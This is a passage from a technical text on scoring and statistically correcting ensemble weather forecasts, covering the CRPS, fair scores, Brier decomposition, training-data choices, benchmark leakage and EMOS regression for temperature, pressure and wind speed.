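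Because the logarithmic score is local, it ignores how far the rest of the forecast probability lies from the outcome. Suppose two forecasters predict temperature in whole degrees, and both give 20% to 23 °C, which occurs. One puts the remaining 80% on 22 °C and the other puts it on 13 °C. Both have a logarithmic score of −ln 0.2 = 1.61, but their CRPS values are 0.64 °C and 6.4 °C. For someone deciding how much heating a building will need, the first forecast was much better. But for deciding which of two statistical models generated the data, the probability each gave to values that did not occur is irrelevant. The logarithmic score suits that task because the difference between two models' total scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that the models gave to the data. Minimizing the total logarithmic score is also equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation.

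The CRPS is more practical than the logarithmic score in most respects. It needs no density, so it can handle a rainfall forecast that gives a positive probability to exactly zero rain. Forecasters can also manipulate the logarithmic score of a density when observations are rounded. If thermometers report tenths of a degree, a forecaster can place tall, narrow spikes of density on those values and score extremely well without knowing anything more about the weather. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting competition in 2005. For most weather variables, where a near miss is still useful, the CRPS is the better main score, and the logarithmic score is a good additional check for overconfidence. Variants of the CRPS exist for extremes and for several quantities at once.

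### Scoring an ensemble with few members

An ensemble has no density, but forecasters can still compute its CRPS by giving each of the K members a probability of 1/K. The expectation form then becomes

standard CRPS = (1/K) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2K²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The fair CRPS changes only one divisor:

fair CRPS = (1/K) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2K(K − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Suppose the members are 18, 20 and 21 °C and the observation is 23 °C. The members' absolute errors are 5, 3 and 2 °C, which average 3.33 °C. The pairwise distances between members are 2, 3 and 1 °C, and the double sum counts each one twice, which gives 12. The standard score is 3.33 − 12/18 = 2.67 °C, and the fair score is 3.33 − 12/12 = 2.33 °C.

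The standard formula gives the exact score of the three values as issued, each with probability one third. The fair formula estimates the score of the distribution the members were drawn from, which is the score a very large ensemble of the same kind would get. The two differ because the standard formula's double sum pairs each member with itself, at distance zero, which makes the average distance too small by a factor of (K − 1)/K. For a calibrated normal ensemble, the expected standard score is higher than that of the underlying distribution by a fraction 1/K, which is 33% with 3 members and 2% with 50.

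Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) proposed the adjustment for ensemble size. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, then set out the general principle. A score is fair if its expected value, over random draws of both the members and the observation, is best when the members come from the same distribution as the observation. The standard scores are not fair. If an event has a probability of 1/4 and the ensemble has a single member, always predicting "no" gives an expected Brier score of 1/4, while drawing the member from the correct distribution gives 3/8, which is worse. If the true standard deviation is 1, the expected value of the standard CRPS is best when the members are drawn with a standard deviation of 0.38 for two members, 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight. Tuning a small ensemble on the standard score would therefore make it underdispersed.

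The Brier score has a fair version too. If i of the K members predict the event, it is

(i/K − y)² − i(K − i)/(K²(K − 1))

The standard score suits an ensemble whose users treat the share of members as a probability, because they have to act on the members they are given. The scoringrules software documentation gives this reason, in *Ensemble forecasts*, for using the standard score by default. The fair score suits comparisons between ensembles of different sizes and evaluations of the model behind an ensemble. The choice of score may not change a ranking. In Ferro's comparison of seasonal rainfall forecasts, the adjustment lowered ECMWF's score from 51 to 49 mm a month and Météo-France's from 42 to 39, and Météo-France stayed ahead.

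As *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes, the fair score also has a weakness as a training target for machine-learned models. If every member except one equals the observation, the fair score is zero wherever the last member lies. Members of 23, 23 and 40 °C would thus get a perfect score when 23 °C occurs, although their standard score is 1.89 °C. The paper uses a weighted average of the two scores, mostly the fair one, and calls it "almost fair". *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) uses the same combination.

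Fairness also requires the members to be independent draws from the predictive distribution, and a correction can break this condition. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studied a correction that adjusts each member using the ensemble mean, which makes the members depend on one another. In an idealized ten-member ensemble that was already reliable, minimizing the fair CRPS lowered it from 0.564 to 0.556 but made the spread 24% larger than the error, so the apparent gain was false. A neural network that passed information between nine members when correcting weekly temperatures also produced a spread about 20% too large. With nine members, its forecasts of departures from normal temperature seemed to improve on the raw ensemble from the second week on, but they were worse when the network was applied to 100 members. A network that processed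 each member separately gave consistent results at both sizes. When a correction makes members depend on one another, a better fair score should count as an improvement only if the spread still matches the error.

The members of GenCast, a machine-learned ensemble from Google DeepMind, may also not be independent. *GenCast* (2023) used the standard formula because a larger ensemble would have to reuse the same limited set of starting analyses, and the fair formula does not account for this reuse.

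The same formulas apply when a predictive distribution is available only as simulated draws, as in many Bayesian forecasts. If the draws are independent, the fair formula gives an unbiased estimate of the distribution's CRPS, though the choice of formula hardly matters with thousands of draws. Sorting the K draws from lowest to highest avoids computing every pairwise distance, because the distances over distinct pairs sum to Σᵢ (2i − K − 1)x₍ᵢ₎, where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest draw.

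If the values are quantiles at evenly spaced levels instead of random draws, the standard formula estimates the CRPS better than the fair one. For example, the earlier normal forecast had mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. Using its quantiles at levels 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 and an observation of 23 °C, the standard formula gives 2.14 and the fair one 1.71, while the exact CRPS is 1.99.

The logarithmic score needs a density, so one must first be fitted to the ensemble members. A normal distribution with the mean and variance of the three members above scores 3.72 at 23 °C, but three members give only a rough estimate of the variance. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives a correction for the resulting bias. The Ignorance score is another name for the logarithmic score.

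### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A rain forecast can score badly because its probabilities are wrong or because it fails to distinguish wet days from dry ones. In 1973 Allan Murphy found a way to separate these faults in the average Brier score. Group the n occasions by the stated probability. Let pₖ be the probability stated in group k, nₖ the number of occasions in it, oₖ the frequency of rain on those occasions, and o the overall frequency. Within a group the average score is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

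average Brier score = Σ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term, reliability, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so a small value is good. The second, resolution, measures how much the frequency of rain differs between groups, and a large value is good. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the weather. Recent papers often call the first two miscalibration and discrimination.

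In the earlier example of a town where it rains on 30% of days, one forecaster always said 30% and another correctly said 90% or 10%. Suppose a third recognizes the same wet and dry days as the second but is too cautious, and says 70% instead of 90% and 30% instead of 10%.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
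| 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Replacing 70% with 90% and 30% with 10% would turn the third forecast into the second. Relabelling probabilities in this way can remove the reliability term but cannot increase resolution. Increasing resolution requires more information, such as another model's forecast or a part of the ensemble that was not used to calculate the stated probability.

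The same idea works for any proper score, as Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*. They compare the original forecasts with recalibrated versions and with a constant forecast of the overall distribution of outcomes. Reliability is the original forecasts' score minus the recalibrated forecasts' score. Resolution is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecasts' score, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

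Applied to the CRPS, this decomposition distinguishes between the simulated forecasters whose histograms were misleading. The ideal forecaster has an expected CRPS of 0.564 and the climatological forecaster 0.798. Both have a reliability term of zero, so the difference of 0.234 is entirely due to resolution. Hamill's forecaster scores 0.614. The forecaster who gets the sign of μ wrong scores 1.390, which is reliability (0.826) minus resolution (0.234) plus uncertainty (0.798). This forecaster's resolution is as high as the ideal forecaster's because anyone who noticed the wrong sign could reverse it.

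With real forecasts, recalibration is difficult because two predictive distributions are rarely identical. If every occasion forms its own group, the recalibrated forecast is the outcome that occurred and scores zero, so the entire original score counts as miscalibration. Grouping similar forecasts avoids this, but the result depends on the choice of groups. Hersbach's 2000 decomposition, which meteorologists often use for the CRPS, can be computed in practice, but Arnold and colleagues object that it lacks a theoretical basis and that its terms can be negative. Their alternative decomposition recalibrates forecasts with a regression that assumes only that higher forecasts should go with higher outcomes. Its three terms are never negative and add up exactly to the average score.

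### Skill relative to a reference

An average CRPS of 1.5 °C may be excellent in a continental spring and poor on a tropical island. A skill score allows for this by comparing the forecast's average score S with the average score of a reference forecast on the same occasions:

skill = (S_ref − S)/(S_ref − S_perfect)

A perfect forecast has a Brier score or CRPS of zero, so the skill formula for either score simplifies to 1 − S/S_ref. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse. With the constant 30% forecast as the reference, the correct 90% or 10% forecast has a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.21 = 0.57, and the overcautious version has 0.38. The logarithmic score of a density has no finite best value, so forecasters compare logarithmic scores by differences instead of ratios.

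Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, as Gneiting and Raftery warn. Murphy showed that, for the Brier skill score, the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Optimizing the average score is still safer, and skill scores can be used to present results.

The choice of reference can also make a forecaster appear skilful when they are not. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 50% in another, and a forecaster always states each town's own frequency. The average Brier score is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. A single reference forecast of 30% for both towns scores 0.21, so the forecaster has a skill score of 0.19 relative to it, despite not distinguishing one day from another. Using a separate reference for each place and season avoids this problem.

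In post-processing, the natural reference is often the raw ensemble, and the skill score then depends on the number of members. Suppose a raw normal ensemble is already perfectly calibrated, and the correction only replaces its members with the distribution they came from. With the standard CRPS, the expected skill of this correction is 1/(K + 1) for an ensemble of K members, which is 17% for K = 5 and 2% for K = 50. The gain is real for someone who would otherwise have used the raw members, but it doesn't mean that the correction removed any bias or fixed the spread. Scoring the raw ensemble with the fair CRPS removes this part of the gain.

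## Choosing the training data

A correction can only account for errors that appear in its training data. Recent forecasts come from the current season and the current version of the model, but there are few of them, so the estimates are noisy. A record of many years gives less noisy estimates, but much of it comes from other seasons and older versions of the model, which had different errors.

A small calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the ensemble mean's errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C, as in the earlier temperature example, and its bias drifts by 0.02 °C a day. (A bias that swings between −1.2 °C and +1.2 °C over the year drifts this fast in spring and autumn.) If the days are independent, the average error over the last n days has a sampling variance of 4/n. It is also about n/2 days out of date, which adds an error of 0.01n °C. The expected squared error of the estimated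 bias is therefore

4/n + (0.01n)²

The typical error is smallest, at 0.47 °C, with a training window of n = 27 days. With 10 or 60 days it is about 0.65 °C. If the bias drifted half as fast, the best window would be 43 days.

### Rolling windows

A rolling window contains the most recent n days of forecasts whose outcomes are known, and it moves forward each day. For a ten-day forecast, the newest training case was therefore issued ten days earlier.

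The two 2005 studies of the University of Washington ensemble chose a training window by trying many lengths. Raftery and colleagues tried 10 to 60 days for temperature, using a weighted mixture of distributions. The 90% intervals were too narrow with short windows. Their coverage reached 90.0% at 25 days and kept rising beyond that as the intervals widened. The root-mean-square error and the CRPS fell substantially up to 25 days and changed little afterwards, so they chose 25 days.

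Gneiting and colleagues tried training windows of 19 to 62 days for pressure, using a regression on the ensemble, and chose 40 days. The errors and the CRPS fell sharply up to 30 days, stayed level until about 45 and then rose slowly, probably because the bias changed with the season. Prediction intervals from windows under 30 days were too narrow, while those from 30 to 60 days had close to the right coverage. The intervals generally widened as the window grew, but hardly at all between 30 and 40 days.

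The two studies chose different training windows partly because Raftery and colleagues preferred the shortest window that lost no accuracy. The weather variable does not explain the difference, since Raftery and colleagues also found 25 days best for pressure, and Gneiting and colleagues found that 40 days worked well for temperature. Both studies used the same half-year of forecasts from one region, so neither number is a general rule.

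Both studies pooled data from all stations, so even a 25-day window contained roughly 14,000 temperature observations. Because the archive had gaps, the 40 training days for the 30 June forecast went back 75 calendar days, to 15 April.

*Calibrated surface temperature forecasts from the Canadian ensemble prediction system* (2007) reported a similar result from a longer experiment with the 16-member Canadian ensemble. It tested windows of 25 to 80 days over a full year and found that about 40 days calibrated the spread well. Full regression left some seasonal bias in spring and autumn, but subtracting the average error did not. This is probably because a regression slope below one pulls each forecast towards the window's average, which is too cold in spring.

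### The same season in earlier years

Adding data from the same season in earlier years avoids much of the problem of seasonal drift. In those years, a window centred on today's calendar date includes days both before and after it, so a steady drift largely cancels out.

In *Remember the past*, Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020) compared training sets for ECMWF temperature forecasts at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, with lead times of 12 to 72 hours. One was a 40-day rolling window. Another added to this window the 81 days around the same date in each of up to four earlier years, for up to 364 days in all. They fitted each station separately. With the rolling window, the regression coefficients fluctuated strongly and had implausible peaks. The larger training set made them much steadier and improved the CRPS by about 3–5% in the median. A single model fitted to four full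 years, with coefficients that varied smoothly over the year, did about as well as the larger training set.

They also tried to stabilise the coefficients fitted to the 40-day window without adding data. Each day, the fitting routine started from the previous day's coefficients and took only one step towards the new best fit. This improved forecasts slightly in the lowlands but made them worse in the mountains. They recommend using several years of data wherever they exist, and a short window when less than a year is available.

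### Reforecasts

Old forecasts come from old models, a problem that reforecasts avoid by running the current model for past dates. Stockdale (2024) reports in *Post-Processing of Ensemble Forecasts* that ECMWF was then producing 11-member reforecasts twice a week and planned to switch to every four days for its medium-range system. Each set covers the same calendar date in the past 20 years, so two sets a week require 440 model runs, compared with 357 a week for a daily 51-member forecast. Vannitsem and colleagues point out that the same computer time could instead be used to run a better model, such as one with a finer grid.

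The benefit of a large training set depends on the forecast. *Calibration of Probabilistic ECMWF and GFS Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts Using Reforecasts* (Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker, 2008) found that short-range temperature forecasts do not need one, while rain forecasts and longer-range temperature forecasts benefit from it. *Exploring ensemble forecast calibration issues using reforecast data sets* (Hamill and Hagedorn, 2007) found the largest gains for heavy rain and long lead times.

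Correcting forecasts of heavy rain takes a long training record because heavy rain is rare. Suppose a station gets more than 30 mm on one day in 100. If days are independent, 67% of 40-day training windows contain no such day, and a correction fitted to such a window has to extrapolate from lighter rain. Twenty years of reforecasts, with two dates a week over a 13-week season, give 520 cases, of which about five have more than 30 mm. Five is still a small sample, which is one reason to pool data from several stations.

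Some of the early evidence comes from Hamill and colleagues, who found that corrected forecasts from a 1998 version of the US global model were more skilful than raw forecasts from a 2005 version of ECMWF's model. Hamill and Hagedorn acknowledged that the old model's large faults might explain much of its improvement. But Hamill, Whitaker and Hagedorn report in *A comparison of calibrated T2m probabilistic forecasts from GFS and ECMWF reforecasts* that correction with reforecasts also improved the newer ECMWF model's forecasts substantially, though by less. The ECMWF reforecasts available at the time ran only from September to the start of December, so this result provides little evidence about other seasons.

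Stockdale notes that reforecasts can easily use the same model as live forecasts, but that matching the starting conditions may be harder. The number of members also differs. By the earlier spread–error formula, the squared error of an 11-member mean is about 7% larger than that of a 51-member mean, even in a calibrated ensemble. A correction that learns a fixed error size from 11-member reforecasts will therefore make the distributions for 51-member live forecasts about 3% too wide.

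### One correction per station or one for all

Forecasters must also decide which stations to learn from. Local fitting estimates separate coefficients for each station. Global fitting estimates one set from all stations. Semi-local fitting pools data from a group of stations that are close together or have similar errors.

Choosing between one global correction and a separate local correction for each station is again a trade-off between bias and variance. If forecasts are 2 °C too warm at a valley station and 2 °C too cool at a hilltop station, the average bias is zero and a global correction helps neither. Local fitting can correct both, but with less data for each estimate. Suppose that biases vary between stations with a standard deviation of τ and daily errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C. If there are enough stations to estimate the average bias accurately, a local estimate is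 better than the global one once the record is longer than (2/τ)² independent days. That is 4 days if τ is 1 °C and 44 days if τ is 0.3 °C. Slopes and spread coefficients usually need more data than a bias, so a forecaster may estimate the bias locally and the rest globally.

Vannitsem and colleagues describe a semi-local method that calibrates the probability of exceeding each threshold with data from the smallest region that supplies enough cases. The regions are therefore larger for rare, heavy rain than for light rain. Another option is to pool past days with similar forecasts instead of pooling nearby stations. A prior can also share information between stations by pulling uncertain local estimates towards a common value.

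Where there are no observations, a correction has to be learned from data at other locations. *Area-covering postprocessing of ensemble precipitation forecasts using topographical and seasonal conditions* (2019) trained global models on 140 stations and tested them at 327 others.

### When the forecasting model changes

A model upgrade can immediately make old coefficients wrong. Suppose a station lies at 600 m but the model's terrain there is at 1,000 m. If temperature falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre, the forecasts are 2.6 °C too cold, and the fitted correction adds 2.6 °C. An upgrade to a finer grid then lowers the model's terrain to 800 m. The raw forecasts are then only 1.3 °C too cold, so the old correction makes them 1.3 °C too warm.

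Forty days after the model change, a 40-day training window contains only forecasts from the new version. The multi-year training set that Lang and colleagues used would then have only 40 of its 364 days from the new version, so most of the 1.3 °C error would remain.

Lang and colleagues tested a real upgrade, the change in the ECMWF ensemble's horizontal resolution on 8 March 2016, which they chose because it altered the height of the model's terrain. In the two years after the upgrade, the multi-year methods kept their advantage in the plains and foothills but lost it at the five mountain stations. The advantage in the mountains returned in the following year, when the training data contained forecasts from both model versions. For temperature, the benefit of more data usually outweighed the harm from including forecasts by an outdated model, but an upgrade that changes local biases more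 strongly could reverse this.

After a model upgrade, weather services make reforecasts with the new version if they have the resources. Vannitsem and colleagues report that services typically prefer a short rolling training set, because large archives are hard to store and process in time and are interrupted by upgrades. Services can also keep the old data and add the model version as a predictor, so that the correction accounts for the change. For rare events, a long record that spans several versions may be better than a short, consistent one. Lang and colleagues describe using a linearized version of the forecasting model to estimate how an upgrade changes its errors, but so far only in a simplified physical setting.

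### EUPPBench, a public benchmark

Differences in training data make published methods hard to compare. A method tested on Alpine stations with 20 years of reforecasts may score better or worse than one tested on lowland stations with 40 days, regardless of which method is better. Demaeyer, Bhend and colleagues (2023), in *The EUPPBench postprocessing benchmark dataset v1.0*, released a common dataset to solve this problem. It pairs ECMWF forecasts with observations from 234 stations in western and central Europe, every six hours out to five days. A gridded version uses the ERA5 reanalysis in place of station observations.

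The training data are 4,180 reforecasts with 11 members each, for dates from 1997 to 2017. The test data are 730 daily forecasts with 51 members, from 2017 and 2018. Demaeyer and colleagues chose those two years because the model's resolution did not change during them.

Their first comparison, of eight methods for correcting temperature forecasts, also set common rules. Methods could use only the temperature forecast as a weather predictor, along with fixed information such as a station's height and location. The reference was the raw ensemble, adjusted for the height difference between model and station. If a method produced no forecast for a case, the raw forecast took its place, so that skipping difficult cases could not improve a score.

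Correction reduced the CRPS by up to 50% at short lead times and by 10–40% on day five. Two methods used one simple rule to adjust the spread at all stations, and their ratio of spread to error varied especially widely between stations. But the method with the lowest CRPS, a neural network called ANET, also pooled data from all stations. This suggests that pooling can work well if the model is flexible enough to treat stations differently.

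The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026), which uses 122 stations in five countries and omits the Swiss stations, whose observations are not freely available. Correction helped most in complex terrain, so average gains at these 122 stations are not directly comparable with those in the original study.

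EUPPBench avoids major model changes, so it is a poor test of how well a method performs when the forecasting model changes. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) provides a longer archive of 20-member operational forecasts, which runs from December 2010 to June 2023 and includes a change from one forecasting model to another.

### Leaks that flatter a method

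A test is fair only if the method used no information it would lack in real use. Such information can leak in even when the training and test files are separate.

Tuning on the test days is a common form of data leakage. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good settings and reports the best score. If chance gives each average score an independent error of 2%, the chosen setting will look about 3% better than it is. With 100 settings, it will look about 5% better, which is as large as the gain Lang and colleagues found from several years of extra data. Real settings share the same test days, so their errors are correlated and the effect is usually smaller.

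Both Washington studies chose their window length on the same days they used to test their forecasts. This probably did little harm, because they tuned only one number and the scores changed little around the chosen value. The usual remedy is to divide the data into three parts, one for fitting, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025), for example, set aside the EUPPBench reforecasts from 2003, 2010 and 2016 for choosing settings and kept the 51-member forecasts for the test.

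Overlapping valid times between the training and test sets are easy to miss. A two-day forecast from Monday and a one-day forecast from Tuesday are both for Wednesday, so they share an observation. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a flexible model can partly memorize that observation. EUPPBench had this problem because the reforecasts produced in 2018 included dates in 2017, which was also a test year. Demaeyer and colleagues removed those dates from the training data.

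Weather persists from one day to the next, so assigning days at random to the training and test sets puts nearly identical situations in both, even when the sets share no observations. Splitting by whole years largely prevents this. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) fitted its models to reforecasts from 1997–2013 and tested them on reforecasts from 2014–2017 and on the 51-member forecasts.

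Training and testing on the same stations is acceptable if the correction will be used only at those stations. It causes data leakage when the researcher claims that the method works at new places, because the model may have learned each station's bias. Testing that claim requires leaving whole stations out of training, preferably along with their close neighbours, which share much of their weather.

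## Fitting one distribution by regression on the ensemble

Ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS, builds on the older regression for single forecasts. It uses all the members as predictors, and it lets the width of the forecast distribution change from day to day with the ensemble's spread. Gneiting and colleagues introduced it in their 2005 paper on the Washington ensemble. For members X₁, ..., Xₘ with variance S², the predictive distribution is

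N(a + b₁X₁ + ... + bₘXₘ, c + dS²)

where N(μ, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Many papers call the method nonhomogeneous regression, because the variance is not constant.

The intercept a and the weights b₁, ..., bₘ remove bias and combine the members. A more accurate member usually gets a larger weight, but the weights also depend on how strongly the members are correlated. The coefficient c is the part of the error variance that is the same every day, and d scales the ensemble variance to give the rest. Neither c nor d may be negative.

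If d is near zero, every forecast has a variance close to c, and EMOS is nearly the same as ordinary regression. This happens when the spread had little to do with the size of the errors during the training period. A small ensemble also lowers d, because its variance is a noisy estimate of the true variance. For example, suppose a calibrated ensemble has normally distributed members, and their true variance changes from day to day with a standard deviation equal to half its mean. If the true variance were known, d would be 1.2 with 5 members and 1.02 with 50, the factors in the earlier spread–error formula. With the observed S² instead, the best-fitting slope is about 0.34 with 5 members and 0.85 with 50.

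When the members are exchangeable, separate weights make no sense, and the formula needs only the ensemble mean X̄:

N(a + bX̄, c + dS²)

This version has four coefficients however large the ensemble is. For the Washington ensemble, whose members came from different sources, using only the mean made the scores up to 7% worse. Some ensembles need a compromise between using only the mean and giving each member its own coefficient. *Clustering-based spatial interpolation of parametric post-processing models* (2024) treats ECMWF's former 52-member ensemble as a high-resolution run, a control run and a group of 50 exchangeable members. The four-coefficient version is still used for new kinds of forecast. For example, *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) fits it separately at each grid point.

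Suppose five exchangeable members predict 18, 19, 19, 20 and 21 °C. Their mean is 19.4 and their variance, with divisor m − 1, is 1.3. With a = 1, b = 0.95, c = 1.2 and d = 1.5, the corrected mean is 1 + 0.95 × 19.4 = 19.43 °C and the variance is 1.2 + 1.5 × 1.3 = 3.15, so the standard deviation is 1.77 °C. The chance of exceeding 22 °C is about 7%, although no member exceeds it. If the members had the same mean but a variance of 4, the chance would be 17%. Together, a and b pull forecasts towards 20 °C, so an ensemble mean of 30 °C becomes 29.5 °C and one of 10 °C becomes 10.5 °C.

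### Estimating the coefficients

Fitting EMOS means finding the coefficients that would have given the best average score on the training data. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose starting values for the coefficients.
2. Compute the predictive mean and variance for every training case.
3. Compute the average score.
4. Change the coefficients in a direction that lowers the score, and repeat from step 2 until it stops falling.

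The score in step 3 is the logarithmic score for maximum likelihood and the CRPS for minimum CRPS estimation, which Gneiting and colleagues introduced in the same paper. The earlier formulas for a normal distribution give both scores directly.

If d is zero, maximum likelihood gives the same a and b as ordinary least squares, and c is the mean squared error of the fit. If d is positive, the method gives more weight to errors on days with a small forecast variance.

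Neither score has a formula for its minimum when the variance changes from day to day, so step 4 needs a numerical optimizer. Gneiting and colleagues used the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno algorithm, which gradually builds an estimate of the score's curvature. To keep d nonnegative, they wrote it as the square of another number and optimized that number. The search can stop at a local minimum, so the result may depend on the starting values.

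In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024), Wessel, Ferro and colleagues model the logarithm of the scale parameter, which guarantees a positive width without constraints. They add sine and cosine terms for the day of the year so that the correction can follow the seasons. They take the starting values for the location from an ordinary linear regression, and the starting value for the width from its standard error. If the first optimizer fails, they switch to a slower one that needs no gradients.

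### Maximum likelihood or minimum CRPS

Gneiting and colleagues compared the two fitting methods on the 39 test days of the Washington ensemble, with a 40-day training window.

| Variable | Fitted by | Coverage of 66.7% interval | Average width | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Maximum likelihood | 72.7% | 5.92 K | 1.615 | 2.490 |
| Temperature | Minimum CRPS | 68.6% | 5.43 K | 1.606 | 2.487 |
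| Pressure | Maximum likelihood | 68.1% | 4.92 mb | 1.394 | 2.327 |
| Pressure | Minimum CRPS | 65.9% | 4.71 mb | 1.393 | 2.326 |

For temperature, minimum CRPS gave intervals that were 8% narrower than those from maximum likelihood, with coverage closer to the correct level. It also had a slightly better logarithmic score on the test days, although maximum likelihood optimizes that score on the training data. But the CRPS improved by only 0.6%, and for pressure the two methods were almost equal. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that maximum likelihood tends to make forecasts too wide.

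A simple case shows why this happens. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C on 90% of days and 3 °C on the other 10%, and the ensemble does not indicate which days are which. No normal distribution matches these errors exactly. With plenty of data, maximum likelihood fits one with a standard deviation of 1.34 °C, because the logarithmic score penalizes the few large errors heavily, while minimum CRPS gives 1.12 °C. The nominal 66.7% interval then contains 76% of observations under maximum likelihood and 68% under minimum CRPS. Maximum likelihood is closer to nominal in the tails, where the 99% interval contains 97.5% of observations, compared with 96.3% under minimum CRPS.

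*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that, for a forecast with the right shape, the CRPS always penalizes doubling the true scale more than halving it. For normal distributions, the logarithmic score penalizes halving more. The theorem is about scoring given forecasts, but it is consistent with the tendency of maximum likelihood to fit too wide a distribution when the model is wrong.

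When the assumed distribution is correct, maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimation both converge on the true coefficients as the training data grow. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues therefore treat a difference between the two fits as a sign that the assumed distribution is wrong (*Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, 2018). They tested this with ECMWF temperature forecasts for 11 stations in central Europe, at lead times from 6 to 96 hours. At an Alpine station, 24-hour forecasts from a normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood were too wide, so too many observations fell near the centre. Minimum CRPS did better in the centre, but too many observations fell in the extreme tails.

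They then replaced the normal distribution with a Student t distribution, which has an extra parameter for the heaviness of its tails. With this change, the two methods gave almost the same forecasts at the Alpine station, and both were much better calibrated. Over all stations and lead times, the t distribution improved the CRPS in 80% of the minimum-CRPS fits and the logarithmic score in 97% of the maximum-likelihood fits. At 18 hours, however, its tails were too heavy, and a logistic distribution fitted better.

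Gebetsberger and colleagues also simulated data from a logistic distribution. When they fitted a logistic distribution to these data, maximum likelihood estimated the coefficients slightly more precisely than minimum CRPS. The argument for minimum CRPS is therefore that it distorts the middle of the forecast less when the assumed distribution is wrong. Trying a distribution with heavier tails may improve the forecast more than switching between the two methods.

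### Negative weights from correlated members

When members have separate weights, some weights often come out negative. Taken literally, a negative weight means that a higher pressure forecast from that member lowers the corrected forecast. The usual cause is that two members are nearly copies of each other. Suppose two members correlate with the observation at 0.90 and 0.85, and with each other at 0.96. If all three variables have the same variance, least squares gives the first member a weight of

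(0.90 − 0.96 × 0.85)/(1 − 0.96²) = 1.07

and the second a weight of

(0.85 − 0.96 × 0.90)/(1 − 0.96²) = −0.18

The second member is a good forecast by itself but adds almost nothing to the first. Its weight is also unstable, and would be +0.20 if the member's correlation with the observation were 0.88 instead of 0.85.

For example, three of the Washington members used conditions from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, and their pressure forecasts had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with one another over the 40 training days for the forecast of 25 May 2000. EMOS gave these three members weights of 0.38, −0.16 and 0.01, while the Canadian and Navy members got 0.36 and 0.29.

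Gneiting and colleagues proposed a variant, EMOS⁺, that allows no negative weights. It fits ordinary EMOS, sets any negative weights to zero, recomputes the ensemble variance from the remaining members and fits again, repeating until no weight is negative. In the May example, removing the member with weight −0.16 changed another member's weight from 0.01 to −0.09, so that member was removed too. The final weights were 0.31 for the one remaining member of the three, 0.31 for the Canadian member and 0.25 for the Navy member.

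EMOS⁺ forecasts were as good as ordinary EMOS forecasts, and their weights were easier to interpret. A member with zero weight added nothing useful to the others, but it may still be accurate. A less accurate member with independent errors can improve the forecast more than a better one that duplicates another member. For pressure, the variance coefficient d was mostly zero under ordinary EMOS but mostly positive under EMOS⁺, which suggests that near-duplicate members can hide a relationship between spread and error.

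### The pressure test

On the 39 test days, EMOS had a CRPS of 1.39 millibars for pressure, 16% lower than the 1.66 for the ensemble after correcting each member's bias. The raw ensemble had a CRPS of 1.61. Gneiting and colleagues calculated both ensemble scores by fitting a normal distribution to the members. Scoring the five bias-corrected members directly gives 1.72, which would make the improvement 19%. For temperature, EMOS had a CRPS 15% lower than that of the bias-corrected ensemble.

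Some of the gain came from a better central forecast, whose root-mean-square error fell from 2.69 millibars for the mean of the bias-corrected members to 2.48 for EMOS. Most of the rest probably came from getting the average width right, since the estimates of d were mostly negligible. The test is therefore good evidence for weighting the members and widening the distribution, but it does little to show whether letting the width vary with the spread is useful. It also covers only one spring in one region.

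When d is zero, the width of the EMOS interval does not depend on how much the ensemble members disagree. In the forecast for Hope Airport in British Columbia on 25 May, the five members ranged widely, from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars. The 66.7% EMOS interval ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9, about a third as wide, and contained the observed pressure. The EMOS interval was narrower than the range of the raw ensemble in 28% of the pressure forecasts, even though that ensemble was too narrow on average.

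### Distributions for wind speed

Wind speed can't be negative, but a normal distribution always gives some probability to negative values. With a mean and standard deviation of 2 m/s, that probability is 16%. Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting's 2010 paper, *Probabilistic forecasts of wind speed*, adapted EMOS to this limit. The usual version cuts the normal distribution off at zero and scales up the rest so that the total probability is still 1. For y ≥ 0, the distribution function of this truncated normal is

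F(y) = [Φ((y − μ)/σ) − Φ(−μ/σ)] / Φ(μ/σ)

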